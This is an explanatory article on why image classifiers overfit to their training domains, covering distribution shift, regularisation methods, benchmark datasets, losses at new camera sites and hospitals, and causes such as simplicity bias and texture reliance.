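# Overfitting to source domains in image classifiers, and regularisation as a remedy

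## What does it mean for an image classifier to overfit to its source domains?

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which are motion-triggered cameras fixed in one place, and train image classifiers to identify the animals in the pictures. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained such a classifier on pictures from ten camera locations in the American Southwest. It made about twice as many mistakes on pictures from nine other locations in the same region as on new pictures from the original ten.

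Classifiers trained on one hospital's scans have the same problem at another hospital. The model is often said to have overfitted to the conditions under which its training images were collected. A common remedy is regularisation, a broad family of techniques that steer training towards some models rather than others. The textbook meanings of "overfitting" and "regularisation" fit this problem imperfectly.

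### Sources, targets and plain training

A domain is a set of images collected under one set of conditions, such as one hospital, one camera location, or one visual style. Source domains supply the training images, while a target domain supplies images used only to test the trained model. A distribution shift is any difference between the distributions of the training and test data. Domain generalization is the task of training a model on several source domains so that it predicts well on an unseen target domain.

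The default training method, empirical risk minimization (ERM, or plain training for short), ignores the domains. It pools all *n* source images and looks for the model *f* with the lowest average loss, (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*), where ℓ measures how wrong the prediction *f*(*x*) is for an image *x* with label *y*. The usual justification for ERM assumes that test images come from the same distribution as the pool, which is not true of images from a new domain.

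Blanchard, Lee and Scott first formalised the problem in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (2011). They wanted to automate a laboratory step in which an expert marks which of a patient's blood cells are lymphocytes. Measurements vary from patient to patient, so each patient is a domain. Experts have already marked the cells of earlier patients, but not those of the new patient. Blanchard and colleagues modelled this as two random draws, first a domain from a distribution over domains and then examples from that domain. Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf gave the problem its name in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013). They defined a domain as a joint distribution of inputs and labels, and asked for a classifier that works on new patients without retraining.

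That last demand separates domain generalization from domain adaptation, in which the developer adjusts the model to images from the target domain, usually unlabelled. Muandet and colleagues objected that a clinic would have to repeat this adjustment for every patient. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) add in their survey, *Domain Generalization*, that developers often cannot know the target before they deploy. The distinction was not strict at first, since Blanchard and colleagues let their classifier use the new patient's whole unlabelled sample when making predictions. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes a set-up for images in which the classifier receives only one image at a time.

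### Two ways to overfit

A model overfits in the usual sense when it fits accidental details of individual training images, such as a white rock beside a bobcat in one blurred frame, and then fails on new images from the same camera. A model that overfits to its source domains has instead learned patterns that hold in those domains, even on held-out images, but fail elsewhere. If bobcats at one location nearly always pass in front of the same fallen log, the log is a reliable sign of a bobcat there but is useless at the next camera. The log is a domain-specific cue, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the source domains but not, or not in the same way, in the target.

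Three accuracies tell the two problems apart. The numbers in this table are invented.

| What the model has overfitted to | Training images | Held-out source images | Target images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual images | 99% | 72% | 70% |
| Source domains | 99% | 96% | 70% |

The middle column shows in-distribution accuracy, which is usually the only test a developer can run before deployment. The model in the top row fails this test, but the one in the bottom row passes. The pattern in the bottom row could also appear if the target images were harder to classify, say because they were darker or more blurred, so it is consistent with overfitting to the source domains but doesn't prove it.

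Adding more images per domain fixes the problem in the top row, because chance features of individual images average out. It doesn't stop the classifier from relying on the log, because another thousand pictures from the same camera will show a few hundred more bobcats in front of the log and make it look like a more reliable cue.

*Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) illustrates this overfitting with a toy dataset in which each data point has only two features, one tied to its class and one to its domain. The training set holds 200 points for each class in each of two source domains. An ordinary model fits these points but fails on a third domain, even though the centres of the two classes there are still well apart on the class feature and differ only in that feature. A second model, trained so that the two source domains pull its parameters in similar directions,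 classifies the third domain successfully despite having a slightly higher training loss than the ordinary model.

The theory has the same structure. Blanchard and colleagues proved an upper limit on the gap between average training loss and expected loss on a new domain, for *N* source domains with *n* examples each. One part of the limit shrinks as *n* grows. The rest shrinks only as 1/√*N*, so it remains with unlimited examples per domain, and halving it takes four times as many domains. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) derive a newer limit in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, which also has separate terms for images within a domain and for domains.

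In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) call the number of source domains needed to generalise to new ones the domain sample complexity, by analogy with the number of data points needed in ordinary learning. They assume little more than that some single classifier has tolerably low error on every domain (at most 30% in their example). They prove that, up to logarithmic factors, the number of domains required grows no faster than the VC dimension of the model class, which is the largest number of points that models in the class can label in every possible way. The number required can be far smaller if the domains resemble one another. A deep network has an enormous VC dimension, so the theorem gives no guarantee for one trained on three source domains. The theorem also assumes that the domains are sampled at random, whereas photographs, cartoons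 and sketches were not sampled at random from a population of styles.

Experiments mostly agree with the theory. Beery and colleagues trained on a quarter, a half and then all of the images from their ten locations, using pictures cropped to the animal. Accuracy at new locations rose from 80.6% to 83.0% to 83.4%, so the second doubling added only 0.4 points. *Adaptive Domain Generalization via Online Disagreement Minimization* (2022) reports that going from three source domains to two, while keeping the total number of training images roughly constant, lowered average target accuracy over four benchmarks from 66.5% to 57.4%. Wang and colleagues found that adding source domains usually narrowed the gap between target error and training error, with two exceptions among their target domains.

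Beery and colleagues also varied the number of camera-trap locations used for training from one to ten. They saw no steady gain beyond two and expected the gap to narrow only with far more than ten. Extra domains may help when they differ from one another in the ways the target will differ from them, and eight more cameras in one region may not add much of that variation.

### Changes in looks and changes in labels

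In a covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(*X*), changes while the relation between an image *X* and its label *Y*, P(*Y*|*X*), stays the same, as when one camera trap fires a white flash and another uses infrared. In a concept shift, P(*Y*|*X*) changes while P(*X*) stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a revised treatment protocol, after which the same patient features lead to different outcomes, and notes that real shifts can be of both kinds at once.

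Under covariate shift, the correct label for any given image is the same in every domain, but a classifier can still fail on the target domain. Muandet and colleagues explained that a model that only approximates the relation between images and labels may be accurate for images like those in the source domains but not for target images that differ from them.

In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) describe a deeper problem with defining concept shift for images. Measuring concept shift means comparing the same image's label probabilities in the source and the target. If the sources are photographs and the target is sketches, no image appears in both. The source data don't determine a sketch's label, so the measured shift can take any value. Chen and Xia instead use a technique called optimal transport to pair source images with similar target images,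 then compare labels within the pairs.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, sort features instead of whole images. They set aside the features that determine the label, such as the shape of the animal, and ask how the remaining features differ between training and test data:

- *Diversity shift* comes from features that occur in only one of the two, such as a new backdrop or drawing style. Its size is half the integral of |p(*z*) − q(*z*)| over those features, where p and q are the densities of a feature *z* in training and in test data.
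- *Correlation shift* comes from features that occur in both but go with different labels. Its size is half the integral, over the shared features, of √(p(*z*)q(*z*)) times the sum over labels of |p(*y*|*z*) − q(*y*|*z*)|.

Diversity shift and correlation shift both range from 0 to 1. Suppose that half of all digits are red and half are green, in both training and testing. In training, 90% of red digits and 10% of green digits have the label 1, and in testing these percentages are swapped. Diversity shift is then zero, because no colour is new, and correlation shift is ½ × 1.6 = 0.8. Colored MNIST, a well-known dataset of tinted handwritten digits, uses this principle.

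Either kind of shift can make a cue unreliable. The log is missing at the next camera, so the classifier loses the evidence it relied on. The colour is still present but now indicates the wrong class.

### Regularisation and its families

In the narrow sense, regularisation is a penalty added to the loss. Blanchard and colleagues minimised the average loss plus λ‖*f*‖², where ‖*f*‖ measures the complexity of the model and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A broader sense suits deep networks better, in which regularisation is anything added to training that restricts or steers the choice among models that fit the data. This choice matters because a deep network can usually fit its source images in many ways, and models that make the same predictions on the source domains can make different ones on the target.

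Several families of regularisation methods don't use information about which domain an image came from. Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared size of the network's weights. Early stopping ends training before the network has fitted the source images as closely as it could, typically when accuracy on a held-out set stops rising. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step, so that no prediction can depend on only a few units. Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of the images, with random crops, flips or changes of colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz think of it as "feature removal", since colour is of little use to a network trained on images of every animal in random colours.

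Another family of methods uses the domain labels to penalise differences between source domains, either in the features the network computes or in its performance on each domain. Muandet and colleagues proposed an early example, which learns a transformation of the data that makes the domains look alike while keeping the relation between input and label.

The remaining two families act on the weights as a whole. Weight averaging uses the average of several networks' weights in place of the final network's, taking them from different points in one training run or from different runs. The other family applies to fine-tuning, in which a model already trained on a large general dataset is trained further on the source domains. It keeps the weights close to their starting values by penalising their distance from them.

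None of these techniques uses target images, so each relies on an assumption about what will stay the same in the new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that nobody can test such an assumption in advance.

### The benchmark datasets

Five collections of images recur throughout this research. The sizes below are those of the versions that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used.

| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes | What mainly changes |
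|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | art, cartoons, photos, sketches | 9,991 | 7 | style |
| VLCS | four photo collections: Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007 | 10,729 | 5 | scene and viewpoint |
| Office-Home | art, clipart, product pictures, real photos | 15,588 | 65 | style |
| TerraIncognita | four camera-trap locations | 24,788 | 10 | location |
| DomainNet | clipart, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real photos, sketches | 586,575 | 345 | style |

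Researchers test on each domain in turn. For PACS, they train on art, cartoons and photos and test on sketches, then train again with cartoons as the target, and so on. Papers usually report the average score over the four targets. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) still follow this practice in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, for models that combine video, sound and other signals. Researchers disagree about how to choose settings such as λ without looking at the target.

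The five datasets mainly contain diversity shift. Ye and colleagues estimated that it dominates in PACS, Office-Home and TerraIncognita, and *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) treats it as dominant in VLCS and DomainNet too. A method can therefore do well on all five and remain largely untested on cues whose correlation with the label reverses in a new domain.

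Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also doubted that some of these tasks are realistic, since the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect and label a small set of them. This objection mostly doesn't apply to TerraIncognita, because a biologist who puts up a new camera has no labelled pictures from it yet.

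## How much accuracy do classifiers lose on domains they were not trained on?

### Camera traps

In their camera-trap experiment, Beery and colleagues tried to make location the only difference between the two tests. All 57,868 images came from one region, so that the same species would appear throughout. They trained on ten locations, tested on those ten and on nine new ones, and used a twentieth to decide when to stop training. At the ten training locations, they trained on pictures from even days and tested on pictures from odd days. Splitting the pictures at a single date would have added the effect of a change of season, since vegetation and wildlife vary over the year. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably doesn't explain the result.

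The table shows the classifier's error rates, leaving out images with no animal in them.

| Test | Familiar locations | New locations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images | 19.06% | 41.04% | 2.2 |
| Images cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 2.4 |
| Cropped images, where one correct image in a burst is enough | 5.52% | 12.06% | 2.2 |

Cropping, which removes most of the background, halved the gap between familiar and new locations from 22 percentage points to 11, so background seems to explain part of the error. But errors fell proportionally more at familiar locations, and the classifier still made more than twice as many mistakes at new ones. Cropped pictures still show the lighting, the camera angle and a little of the background, all of which vary between cameras. Cropping also enlarges the animal and removes the need to locate it, so some of the improvement may have nothing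 to do with background.

The classifier did this badly despite two kinds of regularisation, data augmentation and early stopping. For the test at new locations, Beery and colleagues even chose when to stop training by accuracy at a location outside the training set. They estimated that, with cropped images, a species needed about 500 training images to reach a certain error rate at familiar locations and about 10,000 to reach the same rate at new ones. This factor of 20 is rough, because it comes from trend lines that explain only about a quarter of the variation in the data.

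A gap also appears when classifiers are trained on hundreds of locations instead of ten. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic distribution shifts. One of them, iWildCam, contains camera-trap pictures from several countries, labelled with 182 classes. They trained on 243 cameras and tested on 48 others. Their main score was macro F1, which balances missed animals against false identifications for each species and averages over species, so rare species count as much as common ones. It fell from 47.0 on the training cameras to 31.0 on the new ones.

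Plain accuracy fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%. About a third of the pictures are empty, and a classifier can stay fairly accurate by classifying these and the common species correctly. Accuracy also depends on which cameras are in the test. On another 32 new cameras it was 62.7%, partly because fewer of their pictures were empty.

In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) tested a classifier adapted to African images on American ones. They used CLIP, a model that OpenAI pretrained on images paired with text. CLIP classifies an image by finding the class description that matches it best. They added an adapter, a small set of trainable layers, and trained it on pictures from the Serengeti. The adapted model was 84.77% accurate on other Serengeti pictures. On pictures from the American cameras of Beery and colleagues, it was 27.45% accurate for one group of locations and 16.17%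 for the other.

This collapse may be due to unfamiliar animals as well as new surroundings. The African dataset has 46 classes and the American one has 16, and the adapter had no training pictures of animals such as coyotes and raccoons, which don't live in the Serengeti. Domain generalization usually assumes that the classes stay the same, so this test is harder than most.

The same kind of adapter, trained on American pictures, reached 79.45% and 69.10% on the same two test sets, so the American pictures themselves do not explain the low accuracy. Training on African pictures made CLIP worse at recognising American animals, since it scored 39.14% and 34.67% without any adapter.

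### Tissue slides and X-rays

In Camelyon17, another WILDS dataset, the task is to detect whether small patches cut from microscope slides of lymph nodes contain tumour. The slides come from five Dutch hospitals, ten from each. Koh and colleagues trained on patches from three of them. Average accuracy was 93.2% on held-out patches from those three hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth and 70.3% at the fifth. Half of the patches contain tumour, so guessing would give 50%.

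Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital as the target because its patches looked the most different from the others. They used the fourth to choose settings and decide when to stop training, so the score at the fourth hospital is probably a little too high. Across ten training runs that differed only in random seed, accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. A result from one training run and one new hospital is therefore weak evidence about how the method would do elsewhere.

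Hospitals stain their slides differently, which is probably the main difference between those in Camelyon17. Standardising the colours may not fully prevent the loss of accuracy. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes tests by Kömen and colleagues of 20 pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on tissue images. Accuracy still dropped between medical centres after they standardised the stains and corrected the networks' features for differences between centres.

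*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) compared classifier performance on chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University. The measure was AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random image with the disease than to a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

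| Trained at | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai models both did significantly worse at each other's hospital than at their own. Neither model did significantly worse at Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, too few to detect a moderate drop.

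Later studies found losses of very different sizes. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review of six studies, found lower scores on outside data in all six. In one, accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 91.1%. In another, specificity (the share of people without the condition whom the model correctly identifies as not having it) fell from 94% to 70% when the researchers tested the model on older trauma patients. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, several models that predict whether a breast mass is malignant lost an average of 0.12 AUC on two outside datasets.

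Performance can also rise at a new hospital. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH X-rays to recognise 14 findings, such as fluid in the lungs or an enlarged heart. They then tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, on the findings each site shared with NIH. For one of the networks, average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi.

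More accurate labels in Hanoi probably explain the rise. Five radiologists agreed on each Hanoi label, whereas software extracted the NIH labels from written reports. Some of the network's apparent mistakes at NIH were probably labelling errors. Stanford's test labels also came from radiologists, so the small fall there may understate how much changing hospitals harmed performance.

A classifier can have a high AUC on a new domain and still miss most cases, because AUC only measures how well it ranks images. To make a diagnosis, a hospital also needs a threshold above which a score counts as positive. Chapagai and colleagues set the thresholds on NIH data and kept them at the other hospitals. The same network detected 42.4% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford. It still ranked the Stanford images well, with an AUC above 0.82 for edema, but nearly all of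 the edema cases scored below the threshold. For some other findings, the share of detected cases rose.

Other scores can also reveal losses that AUC understates. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained seven network designs on each of four public X-ray datasets and tested them on all four. F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve dropped markedly on outside data. Both scores account for the share of positive results that are false alarms, which matters most when a disease is rare.

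### What should the target score be compared with?

Most of the losses above are the difference between a model's score on its source domains and its score on the target. This difference mixes two things, as a little notation makes clear. Let A(S→T) be the score at T of a model trained at S. Then:

A(S→S) − A(S→T) = [A(S→S) − A(T→T)] + [A(T→T) − A(S→T)]

The measured drop, A(S→S) − A(S→T), is the sum of two terms. The first, A(S→S) − A(T→T), is the difference in difficulty between the two domains. The second, A(T→T) − A(S→T), is the accuracy lost by training on the source domain instead of the target domain, and only this loss can be due to the distribution shift. If the target images are blurred, for example, even a model trained on them will score badly, and domain generalization methods should not be expected to close the part of the gap caused by the blur.

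The results of Zech and colleagues show how much this can matter:

| Model | Measured drop | Cost of training elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at NIH, tested at Mount Sinai | 0.750 − 0.695 = 0.055 | 0.802 − 0.695 = 0.107 |
| Trained at Mount Sinai, tested at NIH | 0.802 − 0.717 = 0.085 | 0.750 − 0.717 = 0.033 |

The Mount Sinai model's performance dropped more than the NIH model's when each was tested at another hospital. But relative to a model trained at the hospital where it was tested, the Mount Sinai model lost much less than the NIH model did. Mount Sinai's images were easier to classify, or at least easier by Mount Sinai's labels, and this hid about half of the NIH model's loss.

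Even this comparison is not entirely fair, because NIH had only 1,353 images with pneumonia, while Mount Sinai had 14,515. Some of the 0.107 difference may come from training on few examples of the disease, rather than from training on images from a different hospital.

Researchers can seldom train a reference model on the target alone, because they rarely have as many labelled images from the target as from the sources. Koh and colleagues instead trained the reference model on a mixture of source and target images and tested it on other target images. Both models are tested on the same kind of images, so the difficulty of the target cannot explain the gap in accuracy between them. The table gives the results for three of their image classification datasets.

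| Dataset | Task | What changes | Trained on sources only | Trained on a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | detecting tumour | hospital | 71.0% | 82.9% |
| RxRx1 | identifying which of 1,139 genetic treatments cells received | laboratory batch | 29.9% | 39.8% |
| FMoW | classifying land use in satellite images | year and region | 32.3% | 48.6% |

The FMoW scores are for the region of the world where the model did worst. For Camelyon17, the mixture contained one of the target hospital's ten slides, and both scores are for the other nine. Including that slide raised accuracy by about 12 points. More slides from the target hospital would probably have raised the reference model's accuracy further, so 12 points likely underestimates the loss. The estimate is also noisy, since the reference model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.8 points between runs.

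The simpler comparison, 93.2% against 70.3%, probably overestimates the loss. Koh and colleagues measured the 93.2% on patches from the same 30 slides as the training patches, and neighbouring patches overlap at their edges. Accuracy on new slides from the same hospitals could well be lower.

The recent paper *Persistent Cross-Institutional Domain Shift in Narrow-Band Imaging Classification of Colorectal Lesions* no longer uses its old in-distribution score to measure how much accuracy is lost at a second hospital. The researchers had cut overlapping patches from each image and divided them at random between training and validation, so nearly identical patches could have ended up in both.

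Pooling several sources can inflate the in-distribution score and so exaggerate the loss on a new domain. When Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia classifier on images from NIH and Mount Sinai together, its AUC was 0.931 on a pooled test set from both hospitals and 0.815 at Indiana. However, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image is enough to give an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled set. Within each hospital, where ranking by hospital cannot help, the classifier's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, both lower than at Indiana.

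Assigning locations at random is another way to limit differences in difficulty between training and test locations. Koh and colleagues randomly divided hundreds of iWildCam cameras between training and testing, so the two groups should be about equally hard. Beery and colleagues also chose their new locations at random, but they had only nine. Chance differences in difficulty could therefore be larger, though they would have to be very large to double the error rate.

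### When the loss is small

Koh and colleagues also tested classifiers on photographs taken from cars. The classifiers had to detect which of nine kinds of object, such as buses, pedestrians and traffic lights, appeared in each picture. A model trained on pictures from New York averaged 87.9% accuracy on other New York pictures and 86.9% on pictures from California. In a separate test, a model trained on a mixture of day and night scenes did slightly better on scenes not taken in daytime than on the mixture (89.7% against 87.1%).

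WILDS excludes this dataset because its accuracy losses were so small. WILDS sought datasets with large losses, so it shows that such losses occur in realistic settings, but it can't show how common they are.

Small losses also occur in medicine, at least in AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks cases with a disease above those without it. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) describes a chest X-ray system from Thailand that its developers tested on 5,992 cases from 13 hospitals. Its average AUC was 0.970, compared with 0.994 on data like that used in development. The share of disease cases it detected fell more, and was only 66.9% for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

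The loss may depend as much on the task as on the domain. Koh and colleagues suspected that their driving task was too easy to reveal a loss, since recognising a car's tail lights at night is easier than drawing an accurate box around the car. In the camera-trap experiment, Beery and colleagues also trained detectors to find animals without naming the species. One detector's average precision fell from 77.6 out of 100 at familiar locations to 71.4 at new ones. When they took the most confident detection from each burst of pictures, average precision fell only from 86.2 to 85.4.

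Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, built on this difference by using one general detector to find animals in every project's pictures and training a separate species classifier on each project's own labelled pictures. In Idaho, the detector's average precision ranged from 0.885 to 0.988 (out of 1) across regions. It also worked well on pictures with snow, although its camera-trap training pictures had none.

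## Why do classifiers learn cues that hold only in their source domains?

Under plain training, a network can lower its loss by using any feature that helps predict the labels of the source images, whether that feature is a bobcat's ears or the log behind it. Sometimes the domain-specific cue is the best predictor in those images. At other times a reliable feature would predict the labels as well or better, but the network still learns the cue because of the way training works.

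### When the cue predicts better than the object

Colored MNIST is an example of a cue that beats the object itself. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built it from MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits, in three steps:

1. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 the other.
2. They reversed a random quarter of the labels, so that a digit's shape predicts its final label only 75% of the time.
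3. They coloured each digit red or green. The colour matches the final label 90% of the time in one source domain, 80% in the other and 10% in the target.

According to *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), the two source domains have 30,000 images each, so colour matches the label in 85% of the pooled images. For a given label, shape and colour vary independently, so multiplying their probabilities gives the share of images with each combination of the two.

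| Shape matches the label | Colour matches the label | Pooled source images | Target images |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% | 7.5% |
| no | yes | 0.25 × 0.85 = 21.25% | 2.5% |
| yes | no | 0.75 × 0.15 = 11.25% | 67.5% |
| no | no | 0.25 × 0.15 = 3.75% | 22.5% |

The classifier only has to choose between shape and colour when they point to different labels, as in the two middle rows. In the source images, only colour is right in 21.25% of all cases, and only shape is right in 11.25%. The best predictor therefore always follows colour. It scores 63.75% + 21.25% = 85% on the sources and 7.5% + 2.5% = 10% on the target. A classifier that followed shape would score 75% on both the sources and the target.

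As with the fallen log, more images from the same domains would not help. Training on only one source domain would not help either, because colour predicts the label better than shape does, even in the domain where colour matches the label only 80% of the time. The only warning sign in the source data is that colour is more reliable in one domain than in the other. Plain training ignores this difference, but invariant risk minimization, the method Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, tries to use it.

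A small network trained in the usual way scored 87.4% on the sources and 17.1% on the target. Using colour alone would have given 85% on the sources, so the network had presumably also memorised some training images, and thus overfitted both to the source domains and to individual images. Colour alone would have given 10% on the target, so shape had some influence. A network trained on grey versions of the digits scored 73.0% on the target, so the shapes were not too hard to learn.

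The colour rule is also simpler than the shape rule. A classifier can apply it by comparing the amounts of red and green in the image, whereas the shape rule requires sorting ten kinds of handwritten digit into two groups. A preference for simple models therefore gives a classifier no reason to drop colour. Arjovsky and colleagues suspected that cues that hold only in the source domains are often the simpler ones, because a large green area is easier to detect than a cow.

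Colored MNIST is an extreme case because a quarter of its labels are reversed. In most photographs of animals, the animal's shape is enough to determine the label, so a classifier that ignored the background would lose little or no accuracy on the source images. Something else must explain why networks use the background in these photographs.

### When a fully reliable feature is available

Training tends to find simple models first. Researchers often credit this simplicity bias for the good performance of neural networks on new images from the same distribution. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) tests how strong the bias is, using images that place a handwritten digit above a photograph. Images in one class show a zero and a car, and those in the other show a one and a truck, so either half is enough to identify the class.

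Four different networks learned to use only the digit. Randomly swapping the photographs between images had no effect on their predictions, while swapping the digits made them no better than chance. One of the networks reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone, so it could have learned to use them.

The digits allowed 100% accuracy, however, so the networks may have relied on them because they were the better predictor in practice. Shah and colleagues ruled out this explanation with artificial data points that had 50 coordinates. On the first coordinate, a single threshold separates the two classes with 95% accuracy. On each of the others, the classes alternate in seven bands, so a classifier needs six thresholds but can reach 100% accuracy. Networks trained on these points relied entirely on the first coordinate and scored about 95%, even when the learning rate, weight decay and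 other settings were tuned. Networks trained without that coordinate reached 100%, so simplicity bias can lower accuracy even without distribution shift.

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) explains how learning one feature can stop a network from learning another. For two classes, the usual loss on an image is log(1 + e^(−*m*)), where *m* is the network's score in favour of the correct label. The image's effect on the network's weights during training is proportional to 1/(1 + e^*m*). This factor is 0.5 at the start, when *m* is about 0, but falls to 0.007, about 75 times smaller, if an easy cue has raised *m* to 5. Images that the network already classifies by the cue then contribute almost nothing to training, so features that take longer to learn get very little signal.

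Their simplest experiment uses two crescents of points, one for each class. When no straight line can separate the crescents, a network learns a curved boundary that follows their shape. When the crescents are moved slightly apart, so that a straight line just fits between them, the network ignores the vertical direction and its boundary passes very close to some of the points. Longer training, weight decay and dropout did not restore the curved boundary.

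Pezeshki and colleagues then replaced weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's output, which keeps *m* small so that every image continues to affect training. On Colored MNIST, this raised target accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4% without using domain labels. The network still classified coloured images with no digit by their colour, so it had learned shape in addition to colour.

This supports the explanation, but it is weaker evidence that the penalty works as a remedy, because the penalty was tuned on the target. The resulting network scored only 70.0% on the sources, so a developer with only source images would have preferred the colour rule, which scored 85%. Starvation can also be useful when the strongest features hold in the target too, because failing to learn the weaker ones then protects the network from overfitting.

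### Two skews in the training data

Simplicity bias explains a preference for cues that are simpler than the object. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) showed that a classifier can rely on a cue that is sometimes wrong even when an equally simple feature is always right. The paper found two reasons for this, which it calls geometric and statistical skews.

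The geometric skew arises because training a linear classifier leads to the smallest weights that still get every training image right by a fixed margin. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that these weights grow with the number of training images, probably because larger sets contain more hard cases. Suppose that most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. A classifier that uses only the animal needs weights large enough for all the images. One that also uses the background can classify the typical images largely by background, so its weights on the animal's features mainly have to handle the few exceptions and can be much smaller. Its weights are smaller overall, so training leads to this classifier.

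Let *r* be the size of the weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all images. If the cue takes the values +1 and −1, its weight *w* satisfies

1 − 2√*r* ≤ *w* ≤ 1/*r* − 1

When exceptions are rare enough that *r* is 1/16, *w* is at least 0.5. Reversing the cue then lowers the score of a typical image by at least 1, which cancels the whole margin. When *r* is 1, *w* cannot be positive, and the classifier gains nothing from the cue. Since weight decay also favours small weights, it could strengthen the classifier's reliance on the cue when exceptions are rare.

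In their main test, Nagarajan and colleagues used features of MNIST digits that separate the two classes perfectly, and added a two-valued "background". The more closely the background matched the label in training, the worse the classifier did when they reversed that match. They also trained a deep network on small photographs with an added coloured line. Its accuracy fell by at least 10 points when the line's colour no longer matched the class.

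The statistical skew arises because training stops after a finite time. At the start, the loss is about the same on every image, so the first steps strengthen each feature according to how often it agrees with the label. A cue that agrees 90% of the time is strengthened 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times as much as a perfect feature. Further training reduces the cue's influence relative to the reliable feature, but only in proportion to 1/ln *t* after training time *t*, because the updates shrink as the loss falls. Halving that influence requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million. Early stopping would leave the classifier relying more on the cue.

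To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each training image, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. They duplicated the matching copies until there were ten for every contradicting copy. Duplicates add no new points for the classifier to separate, so the geometry of the data stays the same. Networks trained on this unbalanced set still relied more on the cue than networks trained on the balanced one.

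### Texture and shape

Much of this evidence comes from artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work used partly synthetic images because features are easier to define in them. The best-known evidence from ordinary photographs concerns texture.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed these images to people and to convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard design for image classifiers. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used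 CNN, chose the texture 77.9% of the time.

Texture is a good cue in ImageNet. A network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of most objects, still ranked the right class in its top five for 70.0% of images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet's images in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. The table gives the top-five accuracy of ResNet-50 when they trained and tested it on each version.

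| Trained on | Tested on photographs | Tested on repainted images |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 92.9% | 16.4% |
| Repainted images | 82.6% | 79.0% |

The repainted images are harder to classify, but that explains little of the fall to 16.4%, since a ResNet-50 trained on them reached 79.0%. Training on photographs instead lowered accuracy on the repainted images by 62.6 points. Training on repainted images instead of photographs lowered accuracy on photographs by only 10.3 points. ResNet-50 can therefore learn features that work in both domains, but training on ordinary photographs did little to encourage this. After training on the repainted images, it classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time.

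Recent work has weakened the claim that CNNs depend mainly on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the mixed images contain only one shape but have texture everywhere, including the background. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing the background texture made ordinary networks appear more shape-based, by about as much as training on repainted images did. A network may also favour texture when it conflicts with shape, yet not need texture to classify ordinary images.

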